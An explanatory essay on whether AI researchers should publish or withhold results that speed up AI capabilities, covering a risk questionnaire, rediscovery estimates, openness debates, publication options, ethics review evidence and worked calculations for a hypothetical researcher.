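*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) has a questionnaire for researchers to assess how their own work affects existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The questionnaire is meant for safety papers, but most of its 15 questions apply to any result.

Eight questions concern long-term effects. In the first four, the researcher explains how the work should reduce the risk, which dangers it affects directly, which background factors it affects (such as the cost of safety features), and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The other four are tick-boxes for whether the findings are fragile, whether humans are near the limit of what is possible at the task (in which case a human-level AI would solve it anyway), whether the approach relies on human reliability,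 and whether it makes systems less capable or less profitable.

Six more questions concern the balance between safety and general capabilities. The researcher explains how the work improves safety more than capabilities, then argues the opposite side by describing a way it could speed up the danger. Four boxes cover whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, whether it serves general goals such as planning or efficiency, whether the ability correlates closely with general intelligence in people, and whether any safety gain comes from a capabilities gain. The last question gives the researcher space to state doubts.

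Maria could truthfully answer that her method would help university safety groups, but she would struggle to name a danger that it reduces directly. She would tick the box for general goals, because Hendrycks and Mazeika include efficiency and scalability by name, and probably the box for safety gains that come from capabilities. Her answer about profit is a reason for concern. Her method saves companies money, so they will adopt it quickly, and that speed is part of the route to harm. A similar answer would be good news for a safety technique, because companies are more likely to adopt one if they lose nothing by using it.

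The questionnaire thus makes it hard to present her paper as safety work, but it doesn't settle whether she should publish. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, and they don't regard capabilities as bad in themselves. Their questions also leave out ordinary benefits, such as cheaper medical software, and when somebody else would find the same thing.

### Rediscovery time

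If Maria withholds her method, it stays private only until someone else finds and releases it. If a rival posts it after two months, the last four months of a six-month delay have no effect. Quick rediscovery also weakens the case for publishing, because her paper would bring the benefits forward by only two months.

The best evidence usually comes from the groups that could find the result. Maria can read their recent preprints, watch their talks, check who has enough computing power, and work out which step each is missing. She has to allow for companies that don't publish, since one may have been using her method for a year. Publication would then mainly help everyone else catch up. If she asks rivals what they are working on, she may reveal that there is something to find.

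The many simultaneous discoveries in the history of science don't show that a withheld result would soon be rediscovered. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin the idea of natural selection in 1858, before Darwin had published it. But Darwin had written a long essay on the theory in 1844, so the rediscovery took at least 14 years. Historians also notice a double discovery only when a second person finishes the work. If rivals drop a project as soon as the first paper appears, nobody learns how far behind they were.

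A lab can use its own history of being scooped, when a rival published the same result first, to estimate how likely others are to duplicate its work and how soon. For each project of the past few years, its members can note whether another group produced the same result and how many months separated the two drafts. The record has to include projects that nobody duplicated, or every result will look easy to rediscover. Even a complete record is little help in judging an unusual idea with no obvious competitors.

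A rougher figure for the whole field is the time that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combined many tests into one score for each model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Clearly better meant scoring higher in more than 95% of repeated calculations on randomly resampled test results. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

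Other estimates vary with the test and the period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) estimates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came 3.4 months after the first closed model to reach the same score on a different index. In October 2026, Epoch's page *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open model, but a capable open reasoning model followed OpenAI's first, o1-preview, after only four months. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

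The lag between models is only a rough guide to how long others would take to rediscover one result. A developer can match a rival's score without ever finding the rival's method. Others can also learn from a released model that a certain level of performance is possible, but they get no such clue from a method Maria keeps to herself. Her method could therefore stay undiscovered for much longer than four months. Rediscovery could also be faster, because a new model takes months to train, while a good researcher may need only a week to test a single technique. Someone with no information about competing groups could start from about four to eight months, but should replace that range once they learn who is working on the problem.

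AI systems that do research could shorten these times. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration*, based on its own measurements, that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still setting the priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished conference work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with agents speeding up coding and experiments more than the choice of what to try. If that is right, a rumour that somebody has halved the cost of training now helps rivals more than it once did, because a rival who knows roughly where to look can have agents test many variants.

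Epoch's figures don't yet show followers catching up faster. The lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in early 2026. This is weak evidence, because the leading companies use research agents too and may keep the best ones to themselves. Epoch's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind had described but not released.

### What the world loses when a result stays private

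If Maria keeps her method to herself, nobody else can find her mistakes. The method may work only on small models, or the saving may come from an error in how she counted computing time. Other groups could check both possibilities by repeating her experiment. They might also discover side effects she never tested for, such as models ignoring their safety training more easily.

Outsiders often need technical details to do safety research. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that if companies disclosed how they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method based on people's ratings, safety researchers elsewhere could understand it better and follow progress on its known problems. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets the public see which projects a lab is pursuing, which people need to know to hold the lab accountable.

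Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reports that many people are justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values. This matters especially if Maria works for a company, because if she persuades her managers not to publish, they will probably keep using the method themselves. The company would then train more powerful models, which could still cause harm, while outsiders would lose the chance to study the method. An estimate that assumes an unpublished method will go unused leaves out this risk.

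Finally, published ideas spread and become useful. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives the example of the Transformer, a neural-network design that engineers at Google Brain shared openly. Nearly all of today's large language models use it. Whether people see this as a success of openness or a example of its danger will depend on whether they think these models do more good than harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* distinguishes between the parts of a release. Open weights help a technology spread, short documentation allows outsiders to audit it, and complete releases serve science. A researcher may therefore be able to get outside scrutiny without releasing everything.

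The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), separates two questions that people often conflate: whether openness speeds up AI progress, and whether faster progress is good. In the short term, openness speeds up the use of existing techniques, because any number of people can use an algorithm at once and copying it costs almost nothing. He expected this effect to be small because so much was already public.

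Over a longer period, openness might reduce investment, because a company that can't profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for research. But Bostrom thought several incentives would survive. A company that does its own research understands other people's better, gets a head start while rivals copy its ideas, and can sell services that its free software makes more valuable. Openness also helps it hire better people, because talented young researchers want to show their work in public. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed up progress, but he thought it plausible that one developer's decision to be more open would, especially for theoretical work, which is close to Maria's situation.

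He judged that faster progress would probably be good in the short and medium term. His examples include safer vehicles, as about 1.2 million people a year then died on the roads. He thought the economic gains would most likely outweigh the harms from military uses, surveillance and unemployment.

Bostrom is more divided about the long term. If competitors share their code and ideas, they stay close together, and none of them can adopt a safety measure that slows its work or weakens its system without falling behind. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous just as developers are about to build very powerful systems. It could also prevent a small group from keeping the benefits for itself. The right balance may depend on whether one mainly wants to help people alive today, who gain from faster progress, or gives equal weight to future generations, who would never exist if the race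 ended in extinction. Bostrom considered openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals plausibly good on either view, but found openness about source code and science harder to judge.

In 2017, Bostrom described an industry in which most leading developers published freely. They have since become more secretive, so each publication now reveals more that rivals don't already have, and both the benefits and the dangers he described are probably larger. Maria's paper reports a general method for cheaper training, and sharing such methods is the kind of openness he was least sure about.

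### Safety research that also advances capabilities

A researcher who decides to share safety work and withhold capabilities work still has to tell them apart, but many results are both. Hendrycks and Mazeika call an unwanted gain in general ability a capabilities externality. They point out that "truthfulness" includes both accuracy and honesty, and that improving accuracy makes a model more capable, while improving honesty need not. Training a model on people's preferences also tends to make it more capable, because people prefer smarter models.

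They recommend measuring safety and general ability separately, as one reader of Soares's request also suggested. For example, image-recognition models that classify pictures more accurately also tend to be better at noticing unusual ones. A method that improves both along the usual trend makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would. But some methods help models detect unusual pictures without raising accuracy, and those shift the balance towards safety.

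The questionnaires that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in for existing papers show the limits of measurement. One covers the paper that introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team sped up text generation in a widely used software library. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this helps capabilities research, but they left the relevant boxes unticked because other tools were already about as fast. Another questionnaire covers adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. In the original work it lowered accuracy and required more computation, so it appeared to benefit only safety. Other researchers later found that a version of it improved language models.

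RLHF is the most disputed case. Paul Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper that introduced an early version, and he later called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, and one critic argued with him at length in the comments.

The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because the only other lab to build its own RLHF system in the meantime was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano answered that the underlying models had improved a great deal, and that ordinary training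 on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought the public would have discovered how good language models were sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He was also confident that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have refrained if someone had argued forcefully that the work would help to commercialise AI.

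Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on the effect. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to it. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems. These are guesses about a product, and the share due to a research paper from 2017 must be smaller. They are still useful, because by making them, two people who had disagreed for years found that they differed by a factor of a few and could say which assumption caused most of the difference.

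Microsoft's first Bing chatbot later behaved erratically in public, and the critic took this as evidence that chatbots trained without RLHF were commercially useless. The evidence was inconclusive because he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Christiano found a different objection more convincing. Most of the follow-up research that RLHF was supposed to make possible did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100, so he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on safety methods that worked at a smaller scale. This supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice that safety researchers should leave general capabilities to the rest of the field, at least when the safety benefit is years away.

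Similar disputes surround interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Understanding a model may help people notice deception, but also design a better model. Nate Soares, who asked researchers to stop advancing capabilities, has long supported interpretability, but encourages researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis suggest working on less risky topics or, failing that, being very careful about who sees the results. They draw on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. In their summary, it may be best to do some of this research but share it only with selected people and groups. A small group of readers can catch many errors, but they may share blind spots, and they can leak the result.

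The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, went further in 2018 and made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

The caution extended to conversations with other alignment researchers. One person involved later explained that the group feared MIRI's way of thinking might spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. In hindsight, this person wrote, "we didn't have enough evidence to believe this", and the group should have shared more. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes this admission in a broader argument against withholding safety research. It argues that secrecy slows AI development only slightly, while it makes alignment research worse, because researchers stop talking to each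 other, and keeps that research from the people who build the most powerful systems. It also argues that any useful work on aligning a general intelligence will say something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid everything that might advance capabilities will avoid the most promising ideas.

The essay leaves readers to estimate that slowdown, although its conclusion depends on it. A commenter who agreed with many of its points decides case by case whether to publish. He regularly keeps an idea to himself if people will certainly discover it on the way to very capable AI, assuming it is correct. Somebody else will eventually publish it, and he can then openly discuss the safety work that depends on it. Waiting does little harm if nobody can do much with the safety work before then, but if that work takes years, the delay may make it late. He found these decisions stressful and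 did not expect ever to know whether he had made the right ones, but he still preferred them to a blanket policy.

He also admitted that he couldn't judge whether MIRI had been too cautious, because he didn't know what it was keeping secret. MIRI could reduce this problem by reviewing its old private results every few years. If another group has since published the same idea, MIRI can measure how long rediscovery took and check whether anyone used the idea to build more capable systems.

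## Choosing what to ask for and lowering its cost

Maria has several options between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. Someone who wants to persuade her should look for the one that prevents the harm while requiring her to give up the least. For example, if criminals could misuse her code but couldn't rebuild it from the paper, she can publish the paper without the code. If she withheld the paper too, she would lose a publication without protecting anyone further.

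The table below lists seven requests about publication, roughly from least to most demanding. Staged release means publishing a result or model in parts over time and checking for harm before each new part. Structured access means letting others use a system or result under conditions, without giving them everything they would need to copy it.

| Request | When it fits | What it protects against | How it fails |
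|---|---|---|---|
| Add a risk analysis | The harm is uncertain, or readers could help prevent it | Careless use, and defenders overlooking the problem | Everyone still gets the method, and attackers may get ideas |
| Omit some details | A few details carry most of the danger | Groups too unskilled to fill the gap | Skilled groups fill it, while honest readers can't check the result |
| Delay until a fix exists | Someone has agreed to build the fix by a set date | Attacks in the meantime | The fix never comes, or a rival publishes first |
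| Staged release | The parts differ in danger, and early use will be informative | Harms that show up on a small scale | Nobody checks between stages, or the first part lets others build the rest |
| Structured access | People need to use a system more than they need to own it | Copying and unmonitored misuse | Running it takes money and staff, and users may break the rules |
| Share only with named groups | A few groups can check the result or build defences | Wide use while they work | Someone leaks it, or the chosen groups exploit their advantage |
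| Withhold | The harm is large, partial release doesn't help, and rediscovery would be slow | Any use that depends on the release | Others rediscover it, or the researcher's employer uses it anyway |

The order depends on the person, since a six-month delay might matter little to a professor but lose a student a job offer. Some requests also suit only some results. Structured access works for a trained model because people can use it through a website without holding a copy. It wouldn't work for Maria's method, which fits on a few pages, because she couldn't take it back from anyone who had read it. If somebody paid for the computers, she could instead keep the method private and provide university safety groups with cheap models that she trains herself.

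Staged release is no better for Maria. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version of the model. If her first stage is only an announcement of the saving, it alerts rivals without giving safety groups anything they can use.

Delay works best for software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the company that makes the software, agrees on a date, and publishes after the repair. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems, found that research teams did this for ordinary software flaws but not for ways around an AI model's safeguards. Cheaper training has no equivalent repair, so a request that Maria delay should specify another task to complete in the meantime, such as scanning hospital software for flaws, and who will do it. It should also set a date after which she may publish even if the task is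 unfinished, and release her from the delay if another group publishes first.

### Requests about a research agenda

The smallest change to an agenda is to add a safety question to the present project. Maria could test whether safety training is less effective on models trained with her method. This makes sense when the project will go ahead anyway and the team already has the equipment. It may catch a dangerous side effect before companies adopt the method. But it doesn't delay cheaper training, and the team can easily end up giving the question only a paragraph at the end of the paper.

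Moving to an adjacent problem is a bigger change, but the researcher keeps most of her skills and contacts. Hobbhahn found that concrete suggestions like this were always the most helpful. He suggested reward design or inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from their behavior) to people working on reinforcement learning, and interpretability to people making neural networks more capable. Such a move ends the researcher's contribution to the old topic, but it fails if the new topic advances capabilities just as much, or if she only describes the same work differently. A persuader can check by asking which experiment she will now run and which one she will cancel.

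Asking a researcher to drop one line of work makes sense when a single project carries most of the risk. Maria might stop her work on training costs and keep a project on medical images. This won't reduce the risk if one of her students takes over the abandoned project, or if she spends the time on something equally risky.

Changing field makes sense for a researcher only if nearly everything she could do with her present skills adds to the harm, and if she has somewhere to go. It ends her contributions to the danger, but it also wastes years of training that she might have used in safety research. Leaving an employer makes sense when managers control the agenda and have refused to let her change projects. The company loses her work and perhaps some of its reputation, but if it can easily replace her, she has given up her salary and whatever influence she had there for very little. A transfer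 to another team might achieve as much, so a persuader should ask about that first.

### Reducing what the researcher loses

Persuaders can often take on part of the sacrifice they ask for, and they should offer to do so when they make their case. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but*, and many said that pressure to publish quickly left little time to think about harm. Hobbhahn likewise found that people often cared most about how to combine safety work with an academic career.

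A researcher who delays publication may lose priority, the recognition for having found something first. She can protect it by posting a dated hash of her draft. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the draft from the string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. When she later releases the draft, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she had the same text on the earlier date. If the text is short enough to guess, she should add random characters before hashing it.

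The string doesn't prove that her method works. A dishonest researcher could also deposit ten guesses and later reveal only the correct one. A deposit with a journal or learned society that keeps a full record is therefore more convincing. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a scheme for certifying priority when he asked colleagues to hold back work on nuclear fission.

Even a perfect deposit won't bring citations, because researchers cite the paper they have read. Groups in the same field can agree in advance to share credit, either by citing the deposit or by publishing together. Darwin benefited from a similar arrangement when his friends presented extracts from his unpublished essay alongside Wallace's paper. Someone who has read the withheld work can also describe it in a confidential reference to a hiring committee.

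Doctoral students usually can't wait years for credit. Many universities let examiners read a thesis in confidence and will postpone its public release, so a student may be able to graduate on time with a restricted chapter. But a restricted chapter doesn't help a student who needs a published paper by the autumn for a job application. A supervisor who wants a delay should first find the student another result to publish.

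Replacement funding has to cover the same people for at least as long as the old grant, and start before the old money stops. Researchers need a firm offer, not a remark that safety funders might be interested. In a survey of US researchers by Ithaka S+R (2026), a higher education research organisation, 8% reported having a federal grant cancelled in 2025, so some have a recent reason to want any promise in writing.

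A foreign researcher who resigns may also lose her visa. In many countries a work visa is tied to one employer, so an offer from another employer who can sponsor one may be worth more to her than a larger personal grant. A researcher's contract may also give the employer ownership of the result or forbid her to show it to outsiders, so someone should read both the contract and the grant before she promises anything. An employee who hides a result from her managers may be breaking her contract, so a persuader can usually ask her only to argue for restraint inside the company.

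Maria also needs her co-authors' consent. A delay may hurt a student with no other papers more than a professor with a hundred. Before the results arrive, the group can agree in writing on who may release what, who can end a delay, and what happens if a rival publishes. Agreeing is easier then, because nobody knows yet whose career a delay would hurt.

### Commitments that take effect only if others join

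Sometimes withholding a method is worthwhile only if other labs do it too. Suppose five labs are close to the same method. Each would lose *c* by keeping it private for six months but, by its own estimate, would gain a larger amount, *b*, if all five did so. A lab that withholds the method while the others publish loses *c* and prevents nothing, but if all five withhold it, each comes out ahead by *b* − *c*.

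A conditional commitment protects a lab from holding back alone. Each lab signs a promise that takes effect only once all five have signed. If one refuses, the others are free to publish and have lost nothing by signing. If all sign and keep their word, each gains *b* − *c*.

Requiring all five labs to sign gives each one a veto. If four signatures are enough, the agreement is easier to start, but the fifth lab can publish and take the credit, and all five may delay signing in the hope of being that lab. The labs also need a way to detect cheating, which is easy when someone posts a paper but hard when a company quietly uses the method. A trusted outsider can collect the signatures and reveal them only when enough have arrived, so that no lab has to announce that it has something to withhold. Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals, so companies should also take legal advice.

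Individual researchers can make the same kind of promise, but few public statements about AI risk take this form. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The total soon passed 1,200, and the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

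*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a collective request for a government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A signatory could make that request and continue training larger models without contradicting themselves. A personal commitment would specify what the signatory will or won't do, for example, "I will not work on automating AI research until an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards." The 1,200 signatures don't show how many people would make that commitment.

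The signatories may still be sincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all slowed down. People who see their situation this way can consistently ask for rules that bind every company while refusing to stop alone. A persuader could ask such a signatory what they would personally do if staff at the other companies promised to do the same.

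Employees can also send a collective request to their own employer. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The companies could agree without waiting for new laws, though asking an employer to refuse a contract is different from refusing to work on it.

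### Whether ethics review changes research

Universities, funders and conferences have prompted far more researchers to consider harm than any individual persuader could reach. The interviews by Do and colleagues suggest that researchers rarely consider it without a prompt. All 20 computer scientists they interviewed thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Ten admitted spending too little time on it, and four admitted spending none.

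Some researchers had changed their plans after something went wrong or someone objected. Eighteen recalled unintended consequences of their own work, and 13 of them said the experience had affected later decisions. Three had ended a project or given up an idea. In one of these cases, a supervisor rejected the idea at the start of the doctorate because it could be misused. Another researcher changed topic after reading strangers' comments on Reddit about a video of the work. These are the recollections of a small group, only nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas, so they can't show how often researchers change their plans for such reasons.

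Several interviewees relied on their Institutional Review Board, the committee that approves studies on human subjects at a US university. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. A board probably wouldn't review Maria's project at all, because it involves no human subjects.

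Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Applicants for certain AI grants describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from several disciplines comments, and the funder releases the money only after the applicants complete the process. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). It asked the applicants for all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal.

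Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change. One had planned to study wellbeing in buildings and changed the main research question to focus on privacy. Six expected some influence but were too early in their projects to identify any, and five reported none. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

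This evidence of changed plans rests on the researchers' own accounts. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied to the programme because of the review. The panel also sometimes accepted promises about how researchers would describe their work. One team developing a way to sense stress at work won approval partly by agreeing to explain its privacy protections in all later papers.

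By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, to the US National Science Foundation. The letter gave no new count of changed designs, but it described a project whose risks resembled Maria's. While preparing their statement, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that others could use their algorithm to develop poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel pressed for stronger measures. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily asked the panel for more.

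Most funders give applicants less reason to raise such problems. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that their criteria tend to ask about public benefit and social needs. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, urged researchers to consider the consequences of their work early and disclose the risks (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, 2024). These recommendations are not evidence of what researchers then did. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 company researchers and found that a lack of practical support and cultures that favour speed still made it harder to consider the consequences of their work.

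Conferences usually step in after a team has finished its experiments. NeurIPS required a discussion of broader impact in every 2020 submission, then relaxed the rule in 2021 and put a question about negative impact in a checklist. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis that found the 2020 statements uneven in quality. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers skipped such statements or wrote very little. These studies measured what researchers wrote, which does not show whether anyone changed their plans.

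The current rules combine self-assessment with outside review. Authors and organisers at NeurIPS must follow a code of ethics that covers how they conduct research and its wider effects, and the code also informs the submission checklist. For its latest conference, NeurIPS (2026) recruited ethics reviewers to assess up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. In its 2025 guidance, ICML tells authors who use copyrighted data to address this in their impact statement. Two major computer-security conferences, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, went further in 2026 and required a titled ethics section. *Recognition Without Mitigation* reviewed 54 papers on hacking agents and found that only 37% had such a section, and that teams often identified the people they might harm but neglected to reduce the harm.

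*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether conference review changes research. The researchers searched 47,893 submissions to ICLR, another large AI conference, and found 2,498 that at least one reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of those to a later public version and compared the two texts by hand. They found no change related to the concern in 217 papers, and mainly changes to how it was described in 153. Only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as a new safety test or tighter control over who could get the data.

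The 17% leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it may include authors who would have made the same change anyway. Many flags concern privacy or discrimination, so the figure is a poor guide to how researchers would respond to a request to withhold a powerful method. It does show that a long, cooperative reply to a reviewer is weak evidence of changed research. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

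Conferences can keep some of that influence by accepting a paper on condition that its authors make a specific change. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes this option. NeurIPS conditionally accepted several papers in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. For rejected papers, Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags and how they responded.

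Threats to funding can also change what researchers write. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found that after the US government released a list of undesirable words in early 2025, economists at universities that depend heavily on National Science Foundation money sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts. Word counts can't establish whether they dropped the subjects or renamed them. In the Ithaka S+R survey, however, 20% of respondents reported that they had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies, and much of the avoided work may have been valuable. A funder that makes grants conditional on safety could do similar damage if its rules are vague, because applicants would avoid anything that might look risky. Specific conditions and a chance to reply, as in Stanford's process, reduce that danger.

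## Worked cases with numbers

A researcher should withhold a result if the expected harm this avoids is greater than the benefits lost plus the costs borne:

*expected harm avoided > benefits lost + costs borne*

The benefits lost are those that publishing would have brought sooner, such as cheaper models for university groups. The costs fall on the researcher, her co-authors and her employer. All three terms are differences between withholding and publishing immediately, so harm that would happen either way doesn't count. The rule also works for a delay or a change of project if that option replaces withholding in the comparison.

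Often one term is too uncertain to estimate. The researcher can then calculate its break-even value, at which the two options are equally good, and judge only whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The examples below illustrate this with three invented researchers, and every number about them is an assumption.

### A method that cuts training compute by 20%

Suppose Maria repeats her experiment on larger models and finds that her method saves 20% of the computing power, not 50%. A developer now needs 0.8 units of computing power for work that used to take 1, so each unit does as much as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 units did before.

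She can compare this with the progress the field makes anyway. Assume that better algorithms and data make training three times as efficient every year. After *t* years, efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^*t*. Her method is therefore worth the *t* for which 3^*t* = 1.25:

*t* = ln 1.25 / ln 3 = 0.20 years, or 2.4 months

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the method is worth only 1.5 months of progress, because the field would make the same gain sooner.

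Publishing would bring dangerous AI 2.4 months closer only if a leading developer lacks the method, adopts it, and crosses a dangerous threshold before anyone else releases the same method. Suppose the threshold is the first model that can shut down a national power grid without expert help, and another group would publish the method after six months. If the developer crosses the threshold later than that, it will have had the method whether or not Maria published, so withholding it will have made almost no difference.

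Assume a 0.3 chance that a leading developer lacks the method and would adopt it, and a 0.1 chance that the threshold falls within the six months. Since 2.4 months is 74 days, the expected effect of publishing is

74 days × 0.3 × 0.1 = about 2 days

The two days are an average. On these assumptions, publication has a 97% chance of making no difference to the date and a 3% chance of bringing it forward by 74 days.

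If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected effect is 18 days. The 0.4 could come from slower rediscovery, which leaves more time for the threshold to be crossed before others have the method. But if the chance of crossing it stays at 10% in every six months, the cumulative chance takes about 29 months to reach 40%. Maria would have to keep her method private that long, and universities would lose the benefits for almost five times as long as under a six-month delay. With a six-month delay, raising only the 0.3 to 0.6 gives an expected effect of about 4.4 days.

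To apply the rule, Maria has to compare these days with the harm withholding would do. Suppose she judges that six months of lost benefits, together with the damage to her co-authors' careers, would be as bad as the dangerous model arriving three days sooner. Then she should publish, because withholding gains only two days. She should withhold only if the chance that a leading developer lacks the method and would adopt it is above 3 / (74 × 0.1), or about 0.4.

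The estimate of 74 days is also correct only if the developer's computing power stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, the total gain is fifteenfold a year. By Maria's method, the threshold then comes forward by ln 1.25 / ln 15 years, or about one month, and the expected effect of publishing falls from two days to less than one.

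A group whose budget doesn't grow would gain the full 2.4 months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes a performance effect, which gives every developer a better model for the same money, from an access effect, which lets more groups afford a model of a given standard. The largest investors reach a new capability first, and smaller groups reach it later as training gets cheaper. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people may eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If Maria fears small groups more than leading developers, she needs a separate calculation that uses their budgets and chances of adopting the method.

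Follow-on work could make the effect last beyond rediscovery. Suppose other researchers need six months with the method to find a second saving of 20%. They find it in month 6 if Maria publishes now, or in month 12 if she waits and a rival publishes in month 6. Waiting then leaves the field one step behind for a year instead of six months. The chance that the threshold falls within that year is 19%, so the expected effect roughly doubles, to four days. If every step led to another, the field would stay one step behind indefinitely, and the effect could approach 74 × 0.3 = 22 days. However, the benefits of the later steps would also arrive late, so follow-on work favours secrecy only if it adds more to the harm than to the benefits.

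### How fast training becomes more efficient

The yearly rate in Maria's calculation is hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computing power used in training, *k* is how much capability extra computing power buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family. Each generation contains models of several sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so the differences within it should come from computing power. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

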